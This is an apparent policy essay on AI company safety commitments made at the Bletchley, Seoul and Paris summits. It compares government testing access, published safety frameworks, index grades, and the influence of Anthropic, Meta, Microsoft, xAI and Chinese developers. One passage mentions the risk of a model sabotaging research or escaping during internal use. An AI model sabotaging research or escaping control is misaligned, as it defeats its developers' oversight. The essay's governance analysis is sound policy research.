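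Companies and officials keep details of unreleased models confidential, so companies may have shared more than reporters knew. Still, the reported record does not fit well with the idea that safety-branded firms are more reliable partners. Anthropic behaved like Meta, and DeepMind's better record may have had more to do with its London headquarters than with its views on risk.

Access improved later in the year. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute new models before and after release. In November, Hersey's (2024) *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that had come forward for testing in Britain, although the institute had no statutory powers.

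The most detailed recent comparison is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Outside testing of their flagship models looked like this:

| Developer | Government testers named | Other outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Britain and the United States | Several private groups |
| Anthropic | Britain | None named for this model |
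| Google DeepMind | None | Three private groups |
| Meta | None | Eight private groups |
| xAI | None | Not specified |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | None commissioned |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | None | No public information |

On this measure, DeepMind had gone from first place in 2024 to the same position as Meta. DeepMind may have used government testers without naming them, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government findings stay private. But the signatories promised at Seoul to explain whether governments take part in assessing their models, so a company that leaves this unclear hasn't kept the promise very well.

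A model tested "before release" may already be in wide use inside the company before testing ends. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely. Meta said its outside tests were complete before broad internal use. Meta's order offers better protection against a model sabotaging research or escaping while its developer is using it.

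#### The dispute with Washington

The British institute's access became less secure in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, but that contradicts Politico's account of Claude 3.

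Two weeks later the dispute also involved OpenAI. The White House wanted an American review of both companies' new models before the British tests "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Kelly counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its pre-release access after all (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

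Narayan's assurance leaves Britain relying on the companies' goodwill and the US government's tolerance. The White House treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike, and its demand resembled the division of labour in the Bletchley statement. The White House also had stronger tools than any summit promise. Anthropic had a safety brand and had cooperated with testers for years, but the Future of Life Institute noted that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

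### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. METR noted in August 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when the summit opened. DeepMind had published its framework only a few days before the summit, which may have sped up its release.

The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. A METR post dated 8 February lists five more companies with published policies: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR may have updated the post a little after that date. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies.

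METR also checked each policy for nine elements:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing designed to draw out a model's full abilities
- a schedule for tests
- accountability
- a process for updating the policy

The next table combines METR's dates and its comparison for all 20 signatories.

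| Company | First framework | Elements out of nine | Missing elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Before Seoul | 9 | None |
| G42, Meta, Microsoft | By the deadline | 9 | None |
| Amazon | By the deadline | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | Probably by the deadline | 7 | Halting deployment, full testing |
| xAI | Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | 6 | Halting development, full testing, test schedule |
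| Naver | Probably by the deadline | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full testing |
| Nvidia | Around the deadline or later | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full testing, test schedule |
| Cohere | Probably by the deadline | 4 | Thresholds, both halting conditions, full testing, test schedule |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | – | – |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | – | – |

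The "probably" entries are inferred from METR's list of policies, which seems to be in order of publication. That would put Magic, Naver and Cohere ahead of Microsoft, and Nvidia last.

Thirteen of the 16 original signatories had no framework when they signed. Seven of them later published one: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. These seven companies, none of which is a safety-branded developer, are the best evidence that the Seoul text changed anyone's behaviour.

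Six of the thirteen companies did not publish the safety framework they had promised. On its page tracking the policies, METR notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but neither document is a framework for severe risks from frontier models. Inflection had an excuse, because it had stopped building large models before it signed, but Mistral had none. Mistral later also signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, but the Future of Life Institute still found no framework in July 2026.

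#### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax all signed the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but none of them appears to have done so. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a written policy of informing a regulator when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. That policy is a real safeguard if Zhipu follows it, but outsiders can't check the threshold unless Zhipu publishes it.

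Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, have no framework either, so signing made no visible difference within China. The companies may have relied on the Chinese government to set their rules. Chinese regulations already require developers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, although these duties aren't aimed at catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Zhipu's deference to government guidance "complete passivity".

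Zhipu's chief executive nevertheless signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it.

#### xAI's late framework

xAI had only a draft by the deadline. The Future of Life Institute dates the finished framework to 20 August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. It relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which makes it more specific than many of the others, but xAI also wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. Reviewers for the 2026 index called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects them to decisions about release.

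xAI therefore kept the letter of the promise, late. Its case is uncomfortable for anyone who treats warnings about AI as a guide to conduct, given how long Musk had been making them.

### How good the frameworks are

METR's comparison records whether a company's safety framework includes each of nine elements, but not how good those elements are. Six companies, including Meta, G42 and Microsoft, have all nine. By this count, safety branding makes no difference among the larger Western developers.

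The policies differ more in the dangers they cover. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon all included the possibility of AI automating AI research. Meta's 2025 policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and G42's covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to METR, Cohere wrote mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Those harms are real, but governments didn't have them in mind when they asked for frameworks on severe risks. Since the Seoul text doesn't define "severe", Cohere could still argue that it had complied.

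The latest independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and sent companies a survey to fill the gaps. A panel of seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. Each reviewer decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them. If $\bar g_k$ is the reviewers' average grade in area $k$, a company's overall score is

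$$G=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\bar g_k$$

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C is consistent with the other grades, which the institute seems to round down. For example, Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+ (2.3), although its score is closer to a B- (2.7).

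The three safety-branded developers, on the broad definition, rank at the top of the index. That is better evidence for the brand than METR's count, but the index leaves out Microsoft, which tied with DeepMind in the 2023 Leverhulme scores, and Amazon. It also relies on what companies choose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good practices, and a firm that sells itself on safety has more reason to document its practices.

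Zhipu's score also shows that the grades depend little on the Seoul promise. Zhipu came fifth of nine companies without publishing a safety framework, ahead of xAI, which had published one. Reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind had a safety framework well before the deadline, but it also faced the most prominent accusation of breaking the Seoul commitments.

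According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. On 3 April a product manager explained that the release was "experimental". On 16 April Google published a safety report, known as a model card, that didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a mention of outside testers but didn't name them.

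Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google didn't answer when reporters asked whether the British and American government institutes were involved, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

In August a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis. The letter, published by PauseAI UK (2025), accused his company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. TIME reported that Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote in an accompanying statement that treating the commitments as optional risked "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI without proper safeguards".

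Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks "including by U.K. AISI". But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after the March release.

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development, so it had a motive to interpret events harshly. It argued that Google had violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, but Google said it had tested the model internally before release, which is all that promise strictly requires. PauseAI's charge about government testers is harder to answer, because Google could have kept its promise to explain governments' role by saying that none had tested the model yet, but it said nothing for months.

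The British government wouldn't say whether Google had kept its commitments. Asked in July 2025 for the government's assessment, the minister Feryal Clark replied that it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and was in discussions with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and ran the testing institute involved. If it wouldn't publicly judge an apparent breach by a company based in London, signatories had little to fear from breaking the commitments except bad publicity.

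### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version that drops the policy's best-known promise, to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are in the second group.

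The company still promises unilaterally to keep its ASL-3 protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it decided to proceed, and the roadmap sets public but non-binding goals. The company now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

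A pause now depends largely on what competitors do. The commitments cover three situations, and the first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them and delay if it must.
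- If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is probably the situation that worries people most. In April Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too, but it didn't promise to.

#### The reasons for the change

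Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. If one careful developer stops and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. Let $r$ be the risk that Anthropic would remove by pausing its own work, and $\Delta$ the extra risk that would arise elsewhere because it had paused. A pause makes the world safer only if

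$$r>\Delta$$

The old policy in effect left out $\Delta$. Anthropic now thinks $\Delta$ could be the larger of the two, although it says the situation has not yet arisen. It gives no estimate of either quantity. According to GovAI's commentary on the new policy, a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and could have prompted others to act. That would make $\Delta$ smaller, or even negative.

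The same reasoning justifies building frontier models, and has the same weakness. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to conclude that its absence would make things worse.

A second argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. In their GovAI commentary, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund found this fairly persuasive. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer an open admission to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They also noted that the promise had never been unconditional. The policy's second version, from 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

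Making pauses depend on competitors seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to halt in extreme cases. Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds, but a threshold that changes with what competitors do is a weak limit.

#### Whether others followed

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic, saying its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

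The dates don't fit that accusation very well. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, which the Future of Life Institute dates to April 2025, also allowed adjustments in response to competitors. Both came out about a year before Anthropic's rewrite but after its 2024 exception, so Anthropic may have set the example earlier than its critics suggest. Alternatively, all three companies may have responded to the same competition.

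A safety-branded firm that influences industry norms can weaken them as well as strengthen them. If Anthropic's example helped pauses spread, it could equally help conditional pauses spread.

### Why the frameworks spread

The timing suggests that most companies first published safety frameworks because of the Seoul summit. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI appeared on METR's list around the deadline. If they had published to compete for customers or staff, we would expect the dates to be scattered across the year. Competition or shared belief is a more plausible explanation for the three developers that published before Seoul, since they faced no deadline.

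Legal requirements don't explain the first wave of frameworks well. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, didn't pass until later in 2025. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. Companies could anticipate those duties and may have decided a framework would be useful anyway. That would explain why they were willing to publish, but not why so many published within the same few days.

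Law is the better explanation for later versions. The Future of Life Institute connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. xAI published its final version in the month the EU duties began, and it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code. Meta fits this explanation less well, because it refused to sign any of the code but published a framework in time for the Paris summit and has since expanded it.

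The two causes are also connected. According to GovAI, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules built on the companies' frameworks. By getting Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to write frameworks, the Seoul promise may have made it easier for legislators to require them, because the largest companies could no longer say that writing one was impractical.

Legislators have also restored some of what the Seoul negotiators left out. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of companies' own safety evaluations and found none for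 any of the nine flagship models, including Anthropic's.

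## What Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese developers gained

A company that publishes a safety framework because it promised to has made a concession, and it may have gained something in return. For each firm without a safety brand, we can compare what it wanted before a summit with the final text and with what it conceded by signing. If these firms did about as well as Anthropic, a safety brand made little difference to influence.

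Before the Bletchley summit, the UK Government published safety policies from seven companies, including Meta and Microsoft but not xAI or any Chinese developer. There is less evidence about xAI and the Chinese firms, and it comes from public remarks and later documents.

### Meta and open-weight models

British officials had asked each company about responsible capability scaling. In its answer, Meta (2023) named no risk threshold and no condition for pausing. It pointed to the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House that July, calling them "an important first step", and repeated much the same passage in four of its nine answers. Meta thought those commitments struck a reasonable balance between present concerns and future risks. It was willing to "explore" further steps at the summit but proposed none.

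Meta had done some of the testing that officials wanted, checking whether Llama 2 could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It reported marginal findings and said it had dealt with them. But Matthew Gray, one of the two reviewers at MIRI, described Meta as "fighting the brief at several points".

Meta's other aim was to keep publishing its models' weights. It told the government that it had released more than a thousand models and frameworks over the past decade, and that outside contributors made AI safer by finding problems quickly. It conceded that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but gave no rule, such as a risk threshold, for deciding which ones were.

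#### What governments wrote about open models

In its October paper, the UK Government used open-sourcing as its example of irreversible deployment and warned that users may be able to remove a model's safeguards. It added that open models had significant benefits for researchers, including safety researchers, and that these benefits might sometimes outweigh the risks.

Officials also limited their chapter on misuse to models that people reach through a developer's own service, explaining that many of the chapter's methods, such as cutting off suspicious users, are unavailable once anyone can download the model. Meta's entire answer on monitoring misuse was "See response above."

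The discussion at Bletchley was somewhat more cautious. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired Roundtable 2, on unpredictable advances in capability. According to the UK Government, participants saw some benefits in open models, such as transparency, but warned that an open model cannot be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. They wanted an open discussion to balance the benefits against this risk. Roundtable 6, for national policymakers, had licensing and open-source models on its agenda, but officials mentioned neither in their summary. The scientists in Roundtable 8 advised discussing open and closed release "but not too heatedly".

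The Seoul commitments, made six months after the Bletchley summit, no longer addressed openly released models. In the text the UK government published, companies promised security for "unreleased model weights", which excludes the weights Meta gives away. Nobody seems to have added the word "unreleased" at Seoul for Meta's benefit, because Meta had already quoted it in October 2023 from the White House pledges, which Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed.

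#### Influence by preventing a rule

If Meta kept a restriction on open models out of the Seoul text, a comparison of wording would not show it, because Meta's success would have added no words to the text. Political scientists use the term "non-decision-making" for cases where an actor gets its way by keeping a question from being decided.

Preference attainment can register such a gain, but only with a good guess about the default. Let 0 stand for no limit on publishing weights and 10 for a ban, and suppose that Meta wanted 0. If the negotiators would otherwise have written a clause worth 3, Meta gained

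$$|0-3|-|0-0|=3$$

If they would never have written one, it gained nothing. The text is the same in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that the voluntary agreement at the Seoul summit would have addressed open-weight models without Meta's influence. British officials had raised the risks of open-sourcing in October, participants had repeated them in November, and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. Meta could also have had such language removed by threatening not to sign, because a voluntary text needs its signatories' consent and the hosts would have been embarrassed to announce an industry agreement without the largest publisher of open-weight models. Meta's later refusal to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI suggests that the threat would have been credible.

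But the negotiators cut a great deal between October and May, including the demands about testers' access, and they may have cut open-sourcing along with the rest. Meta also wasn't the only company with a reason to object, since Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute published model weights too, as had xAI two months before the summit. And British officials had proposed only that developers consider the risks of open-sourcing, never that it be limited. An early draft containing a clause on open models, with a record of who opposed it, would settle the matter. Without one, it is reasonable to think that companies like Meta made such a clause harder to include, but not that Meta alone kept it out.

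Voluntary agreements favour firms that want less. Suppose that 16 companies must all accept a demanding clause, and that each would do so with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The clause survives with a probability of

$$0.95^{16}\approx 0.44$$

If the hosts want a firm's signature, that firm can get weaker promises by refusing to sign on its own, with or without a safety brand. Anthropic could refuse too, but refusing can only remove wording, and a firm that wants stronger promises has to persuade everyone.

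#### What Meta conceded

Meta still signed a text with thresholds and a promise to halt in extreme cases, which went well beyond its reply to the British government. If taken seriously, that promise limits open release more than closed release, because a developer can't count on safeguards that users can remove. Meta would run out of working safeguards sooner than a company that controls access to its model.

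Meta sets its own thresholds, however. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which Meta published in time for the Paris summit, says the company bases them on how much a model would help someone carry out particular threats. It also repeats Meta's argument that open release makes risks easier to anticipate, because the company can learn from other people's assessments. Within 16 months, Meta had accepted thresholds in principle while keeping its right to publish models that fall below them. This concession is the best single sign that the Seoul text influenced a reluctant company.

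The gap in the Seoul text remains. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how developers and governments treat open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how companies should release advanced models openly. The British institute's first trends report put open models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. If that is right and only closed models have safeguards, similar capabilities will be available without them in less than a year.

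### Microsoft

Microsoft (2023) asked the British government to read its reply together with OpenAI's. On scaling, it referred officials to OpenAI's "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy", which OpenAI had not yet published. Gray thought Microsoft was "along for the ride with OpenAI".

That is a little unfair, because the two companies already had a joint process. They had set up a Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's release. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. According to OpenAI, either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain threshold, but the board didn't decide whether to train one. Gray was also wrong that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks. Microsoft was preparing to have independent experts test any highly capable new Microsoft model for dangerous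 capabilities, including in biosecurity.

Microsoft may have been using thresholds before Anthropic published any, but it didn't publish them, so other companies couldn't copy them. Anthropic's policy was less than two months old, but it influenced the British paper because officials could read it.

Microsoft publicly asked for much more than either summit delivered. In its reply, it supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for developing and deploying highly capable frontier models. Amodei didn't go that far at Bletchley. Roundtable 6 was supposed to discuss licensing, but its summary lists no outcome on the subject, and the Seoul signatories made no licensing commitment.

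A more modest request was only slightly more successful. In July 2023 Microsoft (2023) had promised, with Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, to help develop standards for evaluating large-scale risks that third parties could check independently. The Seoul signatories agreed to take account of emerging standards, but they could comply without letting any third party check them. Microsoft had also organised its whole British reply around four verbs (map, measure, manage and govern) from an American government framework for managing AI risk, but companies at Seoul didn't adopt that scheme.

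Microsoft could have influenced the summits through its own policy staff, its investments or, most likely, OpenAI. Part of the Bletchley summary's wording on scaling probably came from OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI's finished framework fitted the Seoul text well. Microsoft paid for much of the computing behind OpenAI's models and shared a safety board with it, so a text that suited OpenAI mostly suited Microsoft too. But OpenAI would have promoted its own policy without Microsoft's prompting, so Microsoft benefited from OpenAI's influence more than it exerted its own.

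Microsoft's policy staff were more visible but less successful. A Microsoft employee co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which discussed licences, and Microsoft repeated the idea to the British government, which didn't adopt it. The companies at Seoul made no promises about data centres or cloud computing, the subjects on which Microsoft had most to offer a government. Microsoft's investment may have helped it get invited, but it had no visible effect on the wording of the companies' promises.

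### xAI and the Musk–Sunak conversation

Rishi Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on the evening of 2 November 2023, after the Bletchley summit closed. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, published beforehand, reported that Sunak had advertised the interview with a video in which the "10" on the door of Downing Street turned into the logo of X, Musk's social network.

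Sunak told the BBC that Musk had invested in and developed AI, and had also talked about its risks for more than a decade. Sunak was in effect crediting Musk with a personal safety brand, which xAI inherited before it had released a model. But Bengio and many other researchers had also warned about AI without getting an evening with the prime minister, so Musk's fame was probably the deciding factor.

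Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, told PoliticsHome that a government interested in serious policymaking would have invited different people. An unnamed Conservative MP thought the only thing worse than talking to Musk was not talking to him. Both were discussing access, and neither suggested Musk was likely to change a document.

The conversation can't have changed the Bletchley texts, because officials had published their paper on company policies six days earlier and governments had agreed the declaration the day before. Musk could have influenced officials in other ways, so his earlier positions matter too. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. At Bletchley he said he wanted an independent referee to watch the leading companies and raise the alarm.

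Musk's views were clearest on two points, a pause in AI development and a referee for the industry, and what governments did partly resembled both. Participants in one roundtable raised the possibility of a partial pause, and Britain launched its testing institute at the summit. But Musk was one of thousands of people who had signed the letter calling for a pause, and Britain had set up the team that became the institute before he announced xAI. The companies' commitments at Seoul included neither an industry-wide pause nor a required referee, so they promised less than Musk had wanted on both points.

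xAI had a better route to officials in its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who had also advised the British Taskforce. If any of his ideas reached the British papers, though, he could have supplied them without xAI. No passage in the Bletchley or Seoul texts is traceable to the company itself. It gained recognition as a frontier developer and in return promised a framework, which it finished six months late.

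### Chinese developers

Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit but had no visible influence on it. The British government published no safety policy from either company, so there is no stated position to compare with the summit texts. Yi Zeng, an academic, was the most prominent Chinese participant in the published discussions. The record of his roundtable contained a stronger warning about open models than the British paper did. Alibaba is very unlikely to have prompted that warning, since it was publishing model weights itself.

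The hosts made more effort to include Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reported that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies in advance because they had realised that an agreement without the second-largest AI power would be of limited use. Of these companies, only Zhipu signed. The UK government's announcement named Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute before any of the American companies.

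Zhipu thus got international publicity for a promise it hasn't kept. The text also placed few diplomatic obligations on it. Companies agreed to align their thresholds with international agreements to which their home governments are party. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* noted that 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds on the summit's last day, but China was not among them. Even if those governments had agreed on thresholds, Zhipu could have argued that they didn't apply to it. This looks more like a by-product of the wording than something Zhipu asked for, because the clause refers to every company's home government.

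#### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024), a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, organised the commitments. The next table compares their text with the Seoul commitments.

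| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | No development or deployment in the extreme | No equivalent |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and resources | A named leader and specialised teams |
| Testing | Red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release, with attention to uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
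| Openness | A published framework by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline |
| Open models | No mention | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |
| Data | No separate commitment | Protection against poisoned training data, and encryption of operational data |

Singer concluded that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because their language is similar and sometimes identical. The Seoul text also came first. Both groups of companies promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, to disclose its capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to use AI against society's greatest challenges, and two teams drafting separately would be unlikely to arrive at all of these promises.

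But the promises about disclosure and society's challenges also appear in the opening paragraph of the Seoul text, where companies restated their White House pledges. The Chinese companies omitted or weakened the thresholds for intolerable risk and the promise to stop, which are the parts that most resemble Anthropic's RSP. So the ideas they adopted most fully were the ones Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted in July 2023, before any developer had published a scaling policy. Singer suggests that China may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to strengthen its economy.

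Chinese developers would also have had good reason to sign the alliance's pledge without the Seoul summit. The think tank that announced it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), belongs to the industry ministry. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups drew up recommendations and an earlier self-discipline pledge that became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The government also has a registration system for public chatbots and image generators, which includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that 302 systems had registered by the end of 2024.

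Singer's explanation allows for both influences. He argues that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in its own political language, before it joins the international one. For instance, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. Consistent with this pattern, MiniMax and 01.AI, which had both signed the Chinese commitments, joined the Seoul ones in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), although DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not.

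The Chinese process then continued separately. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a new network of Chinese institutions and China's counterpart to the British institute, issued a revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The framework added promises to guard against misuse in high-risk situations and to cooperate internationally, but it still set no thresholds for stopping. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global governance. Domestic fear of catastrophe was probably a weaker motive.

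*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader objected below the article that the new text was only a plan for future work, that companies hadn't yet had the chance to sign it, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first text. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence isn't evidence that it was backing away.

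Western ideas about thresholds reached China more clearly through researchers than through companies. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Elmgren and colleagues also describe a detailed framework for managing frontier risks that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The lab ran its evaluations with software from the British AI Security Institute. Anthropic's policy may have indirectly influenced this work, but the visible links are to a government body and a research community.

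The Seoul summit did not address open models, and Chinese developers have since benefited most from that omission. Concordia AI wrote in September 2026 that China was open-sourcing its best models, and in October that new Chinese export controls would not end the practice. It also reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, although Zhipu had not promised staged releases at Seoul.

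## What happened in Paris, New Delhi and Evian when hosts had other priorities

Anthropic and Google DeepMind stayed among the leading developers from the Paris summit in February 2025 to the end of 2026. Over the same period, the summits passed to hosts who cared more about growth, wider access and independence from American technology, which makes the later meetings a natural comparison. If having frontier models were enough to give a firm influence, the language on severe risks should have remained after the hosts changed.

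Most of the summits' focus on safety disappeared. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted references to "AI safety" in the four main texts and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count is crude because the texts differ in length and governments can discuss a danger under another name. Still, a change in vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 15 to zero.

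### What Anthropic asked for in Paris

In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic said three subjects needed more attention. It wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI, partly by governing the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. It wanted more discussion of security risks, both from people using AI to build weapons and from AI systems acting on their own. It also wanted governments to prepare for upheaval in the labour market.

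Anthropic's most specific requests concerned security. Companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic wanted governments to enforce transparency about those frameworks. It also wanted governments to make dangers such as cyberattacks easier to measure, including through outside evaluators.

Governments gave Anthropic little of what it wanted. China signed the Paris statement, so a passage about democracies keeping the lead in AI was never likely. On risk, the signatories noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and promised more work on transparency, but they didn't agree to enforce anything.

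The signatories of the Paris statement came closest to what Anthropic wanted when they backed a network of observatories to study how AI changes work. Anthropic wanted governments to monitor these changes, and in the week of the summit it released the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people use its models for. But the European Commission had been showing drafts of the statement to member states since mid-January, so the Index was probably released too late to be the source of the idea.

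Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for the three subjects it had raised to be at the top of the next agenda. This request is useful for testing influence because it records the company's position a year before the New Delhi summit.

By the preference attainment measure, firms that wanted few new obligations did better in Paris than Anthropic, whether or not they had lobbied anyone. Meta had proposed no further safety promises in 2023, and the Paris signatories asked companies for none. Governments also listed openness among the qualities they wanted in AI, which suited Meta and Mistral, although openness doesn't necessarily mean publishing model weights.

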